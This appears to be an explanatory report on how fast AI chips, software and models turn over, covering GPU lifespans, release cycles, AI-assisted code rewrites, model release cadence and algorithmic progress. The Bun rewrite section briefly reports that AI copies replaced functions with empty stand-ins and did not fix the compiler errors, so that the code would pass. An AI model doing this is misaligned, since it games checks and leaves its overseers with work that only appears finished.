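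*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) presents evidence that chips don't physically wear out in three years. At the US supercomputing centre NCSA, staff replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s per year, though the H100 figure is based on just two cards, so the true rate could be several times higher. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which faulty GPUs and memory caused 220 unplanned stoppages in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. But Meta was counting interruptions, and a restart fixes most memory errors. Even if 9% of chips did die each year, 57% would still be working after six years.

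Rental prices for GPUs have fallen much faster than the chips have failed. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, but one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. Demand then picked up, and the contract price rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for the older A100 in 2020, and six years later it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58, a decline of about 18% per year. Running an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour, so the owner still makes money.

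Burry's opponents also argue that old chips get reused. theCUBE Research describes a "value cascade" in which a chip trains models in its first two years, runs models that answer users in real time in the next two, and then does work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. The 3.9-year frontier lifespan can fit a two-year first stage because it is counted from the design's release. A chip bought two years after release would reach that age after less than two years of use. New software also speeds up old chips, as the research firm Alpine Macro argued in a note that Fortune (2025) reported.

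Cloud providers have kept old chips in service for a long time. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2016, in September 2026. Microsoft retired the V100 from its Azure cloud after eight years. Zeoli writes that chip failure was not the reason in either case. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's newer GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100.

Old chips can compete with new ones because their owners have already paid for them. Keeping an old chip makes sense until the total cost of a new one, including its purchase price, falls below the old chip's running cost for the same work. Zeoli's figures allow a rough comparison. A $40,000 H100 used 6,132 hours a year for six years costs $1.49 an hour, including running costs. It does the 16-bit arithmetic of about 3.2 A100s, so it does one A100's work for $0.47 an hour, compared with $0.40 an hour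 to run an A100 already owned.

That is close, and the calculation leaves out interest, staff and profit. But A100s rent for more than twice $0.47, which suggests that a shortage of newer chips is keeping them in use. If supply caught up with demand, many A100s could quickly become uneconomic to run. An owner with no spare electricity has reason to replace them sooner, because a newer chip can do more computing with the same power.

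The critics and the companies are partly measuring different things. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that a chip still working doesn't prove the accounting is right or the investment is profitable. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a company expects to use the asset, and by that definition five or six years looks defensible. Brightman's test includes the purchase price, which matters when deciding whether to buy a chip but not when deciding whether to keep one.

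Zeoli's example shows why both figures can seem right. An H100 bought in late 2023 earns about $101,000 over six years after running costs if rents hold at their 2026 level, and half of that comes in the first two years. If the rent were $2.35 an hour from the start, the chip would take three years and four months to earn back its $40,000 cost. The buyer would then lose money if the chip stayed in use for only three years, but would do well if it stayed in use for six.

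Nearly all the evidence for long service lives comes from chips used while new architectures arrived every two or three years. The first Blackwell systems, which began the yearly schedule, are only about two years old, so nobody has yet seen how useful a five-year-old chip is when a new competitor has arrived every year.

### The hardware lottery

The hardware in use also affects which research succeeds. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. According to the paper, general-purpose processors improved so quickly and predictably for decades that specialised chips were a poor bet.

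A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a specialised design is s times as fast as the best general-purpose chip when work on it begins, and general-purpose chips improve by a factor g each year. The lead is gone after

ln s / ln g years

If general-purpose chips double in speed every two years, a specialised chip designed to be three times faster than current ones loses its lead in 3.2 years. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so it would reach the market with little of its lead left. If general-purpose chips improved only 1.2-fold a year, the lead would last six years. Slower improvement in general-purpose chips therefore makes specialised ones worth building, and Hooker expected more of them as Moore's law faltered.

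"The Hardware Lottery" uses neural networks as its main example of a lottery. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the matrix arithmetic badly because data had to wait to move between processor and memory. Progress came in the 2000s, when researchers started using GPUs, which were designed for graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

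Hooker feared that specialised chips would make ideas outside the mainstream harder to pursue. A chip pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than about three years, so designers optimise for models that already have customers. She cited capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs.

The commercial part of the argument has held up well. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some specialised chips also offer more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs, though Epoch attributes part of that to Nvidia's high profit margins. But specialised chips haven't replaced GPUs. Meta's latest in-house chip will supplement the Nvidia and AMD processors it buys, according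 to The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026). GPUs have also become specialised. Blackwell Ultra sacrifices 64-bit arithmetic, which is much the kind of divergence Hooker predicted.

It is harder to say whether specialised chips have held back better ideas within AI. Google had been using TPUs for two years when its researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Later TPUs ran transformers very well, so chips built around matrix arithmetic left room for at least one major new idea. But transformers may have beaten rival designs partly because they suited those chips. Nobody can rerun the history of a failed idea on different hardware, a difficulty Hooker acknowledges.

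At present, the installed base is a smaller obstacle to an idea that needs a new type of chip than the time it takes to design and manufacture the chip. If the new chip took over all sales tomorrow and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would make up half of the world's AI computing power in about nine months. But it would first take two years or more to design and manufacture, and somebody would have to pay for that before anyone had shown that the idea worked on existing chips.

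## How fast do software generations turn over?

Nvidia took about a year to get Rubin from finished design to production shipments. A finished program only has to be copied, so its maker can send it to every user within days. Software generations can therefore follow each other much faster than chip generations, and for some programs they now do.

### Release intervals

Google released a new version of its Chrome browser every six weeks for years, as Payne recalls in *Chrome is moving to a 2-week release cycle* (2026). It shortened the interval to four weeks in 2021. On 8 September 2026 it shortened the interval to two weeks, starting with Chrome 153, as Mason and Ravichandran announced in *Fresher features, faster fixes* (2026). Other long-lived programs have also shortened their release cycles.

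| Program | Earlier interval | Recent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | about 3 years between most versions, 1995–2015 | 6 years from Windows 10 to 11, with yearly feature updates since 2021 |
| Linux kernel | nearly 3 years from version 2.4 to 2.6 (2001–2003) | 9–10 weeks |
| Java | 55, 32 and 42 months between versions 6, 7, 8 and 9 | 6 months since 2018 |
| PyTorch | about 5 months, 2021–2023 | 3 months in 2024–2025, with a plan for 2 months in 2026 |
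| Chrome | 6 weeks, then 4 from 2021 | 2 weeks |

(The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, Java is a programming language, and PyTorch is the library in which researchers write most AI models.)

Java and Linux sped up their releases by scheduling them by date instead of by feature. Java's developers used to wait until all the planned features were ready, so the slowest one delayed the rest. If ten features each have an 80% chance of being on time, all ten are on time only 11% of the time. Now each version includes whatever is ready by its release date, and late features wait for the next one.

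Between Java 8 and Java 9, a finished feature waited an average of 21 months for a release. With releases every six months, the average wait is three months, but developing a feature takes as long as before. Java's developers started on virtual threads, a way to run many tasks at once that uses fewer resources, around the end of 2017 and finished them nearly six years later, for the September 2023 version.

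### What made short intervals affordable

Every release has a fixed cost, because somebody has to check that the program still works and deal with whatever breaks. Call this cost F, and let h be the cost of holding back one week's finished work for one week. With an interval of T weeks, finished work waits T/2 on average, so the total cost per week is

F/T + hT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2F/h). If F is 18 times h, the best interval is six weeks. F would have to fall ninefold, to twice h, for the best interval to be two weeks.

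Automated tests reduce F most directly, since computers can rerun thousands of checks on every proposed change. When a check fails, small batches make the cause easier to find, because engineers have 20 changes to search instead of 200. Even good tests miss rare faults, so companies send a new version to a small share of users first. If a program has 100 million users and 1% of them get the update, a bug that crashes one user in 10,000 produces about 100 crashes in that first group. Engineers can then restore the old version or switch off the faulty feature remotely, often within minutes, whereas Nvidia had no such quick fix for the flaw in Blackwell.

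For Chrome, h has also risen. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can read a security fix and exploit the flaw in browsers that haven't been updated. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) reports that Google has shipped weekly security updates since 2023. AI tools that search for flaws now add to the number of fixes, and Google gives this as one reason for the shorter cycle.

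### Measuring delivery

The best-known measures of how teams release software come from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys software professionals. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines five. Deployment frequency is how often a team puts changes into use. Change lead time is the time from when a programmer commits a change to the shared code to when it is running for users. This is much narrower than a chip's lead time, because it starts only after the code has been written. Change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate attention, and failed deployment recovery time is how long a team takes to recover from one. Deployment rework rate, which DORA added in 2024, is the share of deployments that are unplanned and follow from an incident.

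DORA has repeatedly found that the teams that release fastest also tend to have the fewest failures. Small batches would explain this, since they help teams release faster and with fewer failures, but a skilled team might be fast and careful for other reasons.

AI coding tools have weakened this link. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% drop in throughput (how many changes a team delivers) and a 7.2% drop in stability, according to DXCoach's *AI Impact Brief*. The likely cause was that programmers using AI wrote more code per change, which removed the advantage of small batches. In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was associated with higher throughput, but often still with lower stability, according to Harvey's *DORA 2025*. Harvey told TechTarget that this order was no surprise, because teams under pressure improve speed before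 stability.

DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment from AI describes a dip in productivity for one to three months before output rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) attributes to the report a 242% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. If both figures described the same teams over the same period, those teams would have made less than half as many pull requests as before, which would contradict the rise in output. The same post cites a smaller increase in the change failure rate, from 5% to 6%, in the report's model. With that increase, a team that also deployed 25% more often would have 50% more failures.

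Surveys rely on what people report about their own teams. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other firms, has direct records, although they show activity on its service and not the value of what teams ship. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analysed more than 28 million runs. *Don't Panic* (Meiss, 2026) reports that throughput rose 59% in a year, but that nearly all of the increase came from the top 5% of teams. Throughput rose 4% for the median team and did not rise for the bottom quarter.

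By August 2026 stability was improving. The success rate of builds on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit. This is the order Harvey expected. But most teams still weren't shipping faster. On a typical day they had 40% more unfinished branches of work active than at the start of the year, because AI had made it easier to start changes than to review and combine them. Spotify, where monthly merged changes more than doubled, had to rework its testing and its ability to reverse releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

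### The rewrites of 2026

Programmers used to treat rewriting a large program from scratch as a classic mistake. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky blamed a rewrite for the decline of Netscape, once the leading browser. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes several companies that rewrote large programs from scratch in 2026. The two best documented cases are Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, and the software that runs GitHub's Copilot coding agent.

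| | Bun | Copilot agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size of the new program | about 780,000 lines, from 535,000 | over 800,000 lines |
| Duration | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Engineers' estimate without AI | three engineers for a year | a whole team for one or two years |

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, moved it from Zig to Rust. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. He spent three hours working out with Claude, Anthropic's model, how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others, which saw only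 the result, looked for reasons it was wrong.

The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves. At one point they replaced functions with empty stand-ins instead of fixing them, and Sumner had to change the reviewers' instructions. Then they worked through Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. These tests are in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on the new program. Within two days the number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23.

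GitHub went more slowly to avoid switching everything at once. Its engineers replaced one component at a time, in 128 pull requests, running the existing tests throughout and shipping 135 releases along the way. The lead engineer, Stephen Toub, estimates that he spent about three weeks on it, so the longer schedule didn't mean proportionally more work for him. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages, and that no person read all 800,000 lines. GitHub measured the new version as three to six times faster in its normal configuration.

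Both projects belong to companies that sell AI coding tools, and the engineers themselves estimated how long the work would have taken people. But the new programs are in use. Anthropic, which owns Bun, started shipping the Rust version in Claude Code on 17 June, about six weeks after the rewrite began, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. Those six weeks are a fairer measure of the lead time than 11 days.

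Speed helps for another reason. While a team rewrites a program, other people keep adding to the old one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives the example of a nine-month rewrite that finds another six months of new features waiting at the end. Those six months bring four more, and so on. If D is the time to rewrite the program as it stands and q is the amount of new rewriting work that arrives per unit of time, the total is

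D / (1 − q)

With D at nine months and q at two-thirds, the rewrite takes 27 months. If rewriting becomes thirty times faster and the old program grows at the same rate, D falls to nine days and q to about 0.02, so the rewrite takes just over nine days, almost ninety times less than before. Some of this advantage disappears if AI also makes the old program grow faster.

Rewrites suit AI agents because the old program already defines the right answer. An agent can run both versions on any input and keep working until their outputs match. Nobody can check a new product this way, because its designers are still deciding what it should do. The method also misses behaviour that the tests don't cover. Bun's rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, an instruction sat inside a check that Zig always runs. Rust omits the equivalent check from finished releases, so the test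 version worked but the release lacked the instruction.

In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) had a model translate a coding agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, using scores on public benchmarks to guide the work. Similar scores show that both versions can do the benchmark tasks, but the versions may still behave differently on other tasks.

Old business software often has few tests, which is a problem for a Microsoft project's stated goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." Speed is no longer the obstacle, since Sumner's rate was already higher, at about 1.5 million lines a month. But a bank whose main system has no reliable tests would first have to write them and find out which of the system's odd behaviours its customers depend on. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a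 few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line system in months.

### What turns over slowly

Programmers still use Fortran, from 1957, and C, from the early 1970s. The JPEG image format dates from 1992, and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, from 2007. All four have gained features. Adding to an interface, the set of rules by which one program uses another, is easy because existing programs can ignore the addition, but removing or changing something breaks every program that depends on it.

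A new software generation can take more than a decade to replace the old one. Python 3, released in December 2008, could not run many Python 2 programs, and the developers supported Python 2 until January 2020. An application could not switch until every library it used had switched, and those libraries depended on other libraries. If there are five layers of software and each takes a year to switch after the one below it, the top layer will not be ready for five years, even if nobody objects to the change.

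Users also resist frequent change. Google still offers businesses a version of Chrome that updates every eight weeks, Notebookcheck reports. Developers of browser-based video-calling services have half as long as before to test against each version, according to BlogGeek.me's *Chrome moves to a 2 week release cycle*. Although a new version of Java comes out every six months, New Relic, a monitoring company, found in 2024 that about 29% of the Java applications it tracked still ran Java 8, released ten years earlier.

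Using AI to rewrite code reduces part of the work of changing an interface. Suppose 10,000 programs depend on the interface and each takes an engineer a week to adapt, for a total of about 200 engineer-years. If AI cuts the week to an hour, the total falls to about five engineer-years. But somebody still has to reach the 10,000 owners, and each owner has to test and release the result. AI also can't update a device that no longer receives updates, and old files still need programs that can read them.

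Bun and GitHub avoided this problem by changing only what was behind the interface, so programs written for Bun did not have to change and the tests still worked. So far, AI has mainly sped up the turnover of code that one owner controls. It can also make it easier to stop using software that someone else controls. Upgrading React Native, a shared framework for phone apps, would have amounted to a small rewrite for Shopify, so it chose to write separate iPhone and Android apps instead. A core team of six rebuilt its Shop app in 12 weeks.

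CUDA is a plausible next candidate because an agent can check a GPU program's outputs and measure its speed. But a direct translation is rarely enough, because code tuned for Nvidia's memory and arithmetic units may run slowly on another company's chip until somebody reorganises it.

### Software for new chips

The same tuning problem arises between generations of Nvidia's own chips. Old CUDA programs usually run on a new GPU from the start, but they may reach only a small fraction of its full speed.

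Attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others, is an example of software lagging behind hardware. FlashAttention-2, a widely used open program for it, reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah and colleagues, July 2024) reached up to 75% at 16-bit precision. It used the H100's ability to fetch data while computing, and did other arithmetic during the matrix multiplications. By then the H100 had been shipping for nearly two years, and its successor, Blackwell, followed within six months. Nvidia's closed library had already achieved similar speeds in some cases, so the delay was longest for people who relied on open software.

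Blackwell needed different software again. Its matrix units were about twice as fast as the H100's, but the units that compute exponentials, which attention also needs, had hardly improved. FlashAttention-4 therefore computes some exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units instead. Its developers first presented it in August 2025, seven to nine months after Blackwell's first production shipments, and later reported that it reached 71% of the chip's peak speed.

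Software updates speed up whole models less evenly. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which companies submit their own results, Nvidia's software made the same H100s up to 54% faster at inference between September 2022 and April 2023. Inference speed on GPT-J, a language model, nearly tripled in the six months to March 2024, after Nvidia introduced a library for running such models. Training on 512 H100s became only 27% faster over the year to June 2024.

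Early benchmarks can therefore mislead a buyer. Suppose a new chip has 2.5 times the peak speed of its predecessor, but the first software for it reaches 35% of that peak while well-tuned software on the old chip reaches 75%. On launch day, the new chip is only 1.17 times as fast. If good software takes eight months to arrive and new architectures are 18 to 21 months apart, the chip runs well below its eventual speed for about 40% of its time as the newest model.

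## How fast do AI models and training methods turn over?

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can switch every user to a new one overnight, because nobody has to install anything. Producing the new model takes longer, since the largest training runs last for months. But companies can keep improving a model after such a run, and since 2024 the leading laboratories have released many more of these intermediate versions.

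### Numbered generations

The table shows when OpenAI and Anthropic launched the first model of each numbered generation. Most of the dates from 2023 onwards come from Epoch AI, and the GPT-5 date comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The table gives only a latest possible date for GPT-6. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that Epoch had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 17 November 2026.

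| OpenAI | Launch | Months since previous | Anthropic | Launch | Months since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | | Claude | March 2023 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 | Claude 2 | July 2023 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | Claude 3 | March 2024 | 8 |
| GPT-6 series | by mid-November 2026 | 15 or fewer | Claude 4 | May 2025 | 15 |
| | | | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 13 |

Anthropic now releases numbered generations more slowly than it did in 2023, but it releases models far more often. Segreto (2026) calculated in *The Release Clock* that the average gap between Anthropic's major releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's gap fell from 103 days to 52 and then 35 over the same periods.

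Most of those extra releases are revisions within a numbered generation. Segreto thinks part of the change was a one-time switch, in which companies stopped saving their improvements for a yearly flagship. Halving the gap again would therefore need something else, such as shorter training runs.

### Why the counts for 2026 disagree

Published counts for 2026 range from two new models every three days to one every three weeks. Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026) uses the loosest rule for what counts as a new model, and SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) uses the strictest. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, and Segreto's count fall in between.

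| Count | Laboratories | What it counts | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | "major" laboratories | models in a benchmarking firm's catalogue | 1.5 days |
| Keenable | 10 | public frontier language models | 3.9 days |
| Segreto | 7 | flagship text and reasoning models, with same-day launches counted once | 8 days |
| SwiftAlerts | 5 | flagships and major versions, without point releases | 21 days |

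The gap between model releases also shrinks as more laboratories release models. If five laboratories each release a model every 100 days, a new one appears every 20 days on average. With ten laboratories, the average gap would fall to 10 days, even though none of them had sped up. SwiftAlerts' 21-day figure combines six models a year from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from DeepSeek and none from Meta, so even the fastest laboratory averaged two months per model.

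Segreto attributes the short industry-wide gap between releases largely to pooling releases from different laboratories. Pooling explains how the gap can be 8 days when no laboratory releases much more than once a month. It explains less of the fall from 29 days in 2024, because OpenAI and Anthropic made about half the releases in both 2024 and 2026 and were releasing three to four times as often by 2026.

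The lists are incomplete. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both list no frontier model from Meta after April 2025, but Epoch AI's data include Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026. SwiftAlerts also warns that a laboratory may release models more often because it has more money, has better managers, or has simply decided to.

### Models that set a record

Counting only models that beat every earlier one avoids most of these problems, because a minor variant or a model from an extra laboratory counts only if it sets a new record. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

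GPT-4 held the record on this index for almost a year, from March 2023 until the end of February 2024. New records became more frequent with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

| Record-setting model | Developer | Release | Days since previous record | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
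| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | | |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 104 | 2.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 55 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 58 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 61 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 42 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | 2.0 |
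| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 47 | 0.8 |

Up to GPT-5, a record score lasted 66 days on average, and the next model beat it by 2.7 points. After GPT-5, records lasted 44 days and the gain was 1.8 points. The interval and the gain both fell by a third, so the top score rose by nearly 15 points a year in both periods.

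That result depends on where we split the series. Splitting it at GPT-5 Pro instead gives 13 points a year before and 18 after, because GPT-5 Pro hardly improved on GPT-5. Most scores have a margin of error of a few points, larger than nearly every gain in the table, so some of these records may not be real improvements. We can't rule out a modest acceleration within the period.

Requiring a minimum gain makes the intervals between records steadier. It also makes them depend mainly on how fast models improve, and a laboratory can't shorten them much by dividing an improvement into several releases. If a model has to beat the last qualifying record by at least three ECI points, records came an average of 98 days apart between September 2024 and April 2026. Tunguz used the same threshold on a different index and found a median of about three and a half months.

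Other indices give different histories. In the one Keenable used, the average of the last five gaps between new leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Scores within a single index also change as its makers add data. Globaia, which charts Epoch's figures, now puts the frontier at 174 and GPT-4 at 122, but Epoch's September data had GPT-4 at 126, so the 174 can't be compared directly with the scores in the table.

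### Retirement

Most users can no longer use a model once its developer stops running it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates for models on its own service, and Microsoft publishes a schedule for its Azure cloud, which also offers OpenAI's models.

| Model | Launch | End of OpenAI's service | Months | End on Azure | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 | | |
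| GPT-4o, first version | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 | October 2026 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | | | October 2026 | 18 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 | October 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 | February 2027 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | | | December 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | | | April 2027 | 12 |

Azure plans to retire most OpenAI models released from April to November 2025 after eighteen months, and most later ones after twelve. As a result, GPT-5.2 is due to leave Azure two months before the older GPT-5. These dates come from schedules published in mid-2026, and the companies can still change them.

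OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. At one major release every 35 days, about five newer OpenAI models appear during a six-month notice period. If each model stayed in service for twelve months, about ten would be available at any time.

A model whose parameters anyone can download can remain in use after a hosting provider retires it. Microsoft scheduled DeepSeek-R1's removal from Azure for August 2026, but anyone with a copy and enough chips can keep running it.

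Most use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, is of models below the frontier. Tunguz found that models scoring more than 10% below the best one handled 84% of the tokens there. In mid-August 2026, six models with a blended price of about $0.50 per million tokens handled 80% of the volume, while Claude Fable 5 cost $20. OpenRouter doesn't record use of the laboratories' own services, where customers may choose the newest models more often.

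### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of capability with eight possible growth curves. The measures were the ECI; an index of mathematics benchmarks; an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks; and the time horizon calculated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time.

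Epoch built the mathematics index with a method from educational testing. A model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the answers together yields an ability for every model, even if two models never took the same test, as long as other models connect them.

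The eight curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. One used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch tested each curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the releases up to some date and measured how far off the curve's predictions were for the next six months. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve, and repeated this to the end of the data.

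The two separate lines predicted best for three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test supports a speed-up but does not establish which curve it follows.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that AI labs haven't trained models for much. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that showed faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so labs can train models on these problems automatically. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

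More frequent releases could have made progress appear to accelerate. Suppose a laboratory improves its models steadily by 12 points a year but releases one only every January. The public frontier then lags behind the laboratory by 6 points on average. If the laboratory switches to monthly releases, the average lag drops to half a point. The public frontier gains 5.5 points on its old trend, even though the research is no faster.

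To remove the steps, Epoch also drew a straight line from each record to the next and read off a value for every day. It calculated prediction errors by day as well as by release, because counting by release gives a month with six launches six times the weight of a month with one. The main conclusions held either way.

The later ECI data are consistent with this. The frontier for models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year up to early 2025, while the frontier for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still reported 14 points a year in November 2026. The exact ratio between the two rates depends on the ECI's scale, since a different statistical model could space the same scores differently.

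The industry trend also hides differences between laboratories. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, which led the field at the time, and that Anthropic's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement only in late 2025. Epoch's data are consistent with the later acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and by 21 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5.

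Many people attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to coding agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suspects it came from training reasoning models, which had given OpenAI the same gain a year earlier. If so, each lab sped up once, and we should expect frontier models to keep improving at the new rate rather than speed up again. We can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right.

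### How researchers measure better methods

AI models become more capable partly because laboratories use more computation and partly because their methods improve. Algorithmic progress measures only the improvement in methods, as the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given performance.

Researchers estimate how fast training methods improve by fitting a formula to many models, since two models released years apart rarely perform exactly alike. The formula predicts a model's loss, a measure of its errors, from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. Researchers also assume that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying computation by a constant factor, and they use the factor that fits best as their estimate.

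*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of algorithmic progress in language models. Epoch AI's halving time of eight months is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4, and a 2025 study called *Price of Progress* estimated about 3. The three figures are close but measure different things. Epoch's figure concerns the computation used to train models, while *Price of Progress* starts from the cost of running them and removes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

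According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023, a higher estimate than the 1.35 Epoch published in 2025. Together, these two factors account for the roughly fivefold growth. If better methods contribute another factor of 3, the effective computation in a frontier model grows about 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets provide a little under half of that growth, methods about 40% and better chips about 15%.

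Published research probably understates how good the best methods are, because laboratories keep many of theirs secret. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for around $0.5 million. DeepSeek had released that model less than five months earlier. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a fiftyfold saving would take about three and a half years, so an estimate based on published models can fall far short of what a single company has achieved.

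### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying the factors this way assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main innovations from 2012 to 2023, which accounted for less than a tenfold saving. Published results for other innovations added less than another tenfold, so the total at small scale was under 100-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of about 22,000-fold for the same period.

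Most of the missing gain depended on model size. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, with increasing amounts of computation, and the transformer's advantage grew as the models did. When they extrapolated to the size of frontier models, they could account for a 6,930-fold improvement, most of it from the change from LSTMs to transformers. Many of the other innovations saved about the same proportion of computation at any size.

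To see what this does to a yearly rate, suppose that a method divides the necessary computation by

(C / C₀)^0.3

where C is the size of the training run and C₀ is the size at which the method breaks even. It saves a factor of 8 in a run a thousand times larger than C₀ and a factor of 63 in one a million times larger. A laboratory that uses the method and increases its training computation fivefold every year will see its advantage over the old method grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, with no new idea at all.

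Part of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may therefore be a few old ones producing larger gains as budgets grow. Progress has been much slower for a university group that trains only small models. A hundredfold improvement over eleven years is a factor of 1.5 a year, compared with 2.5 a year for the full 22,000-fold improvement.

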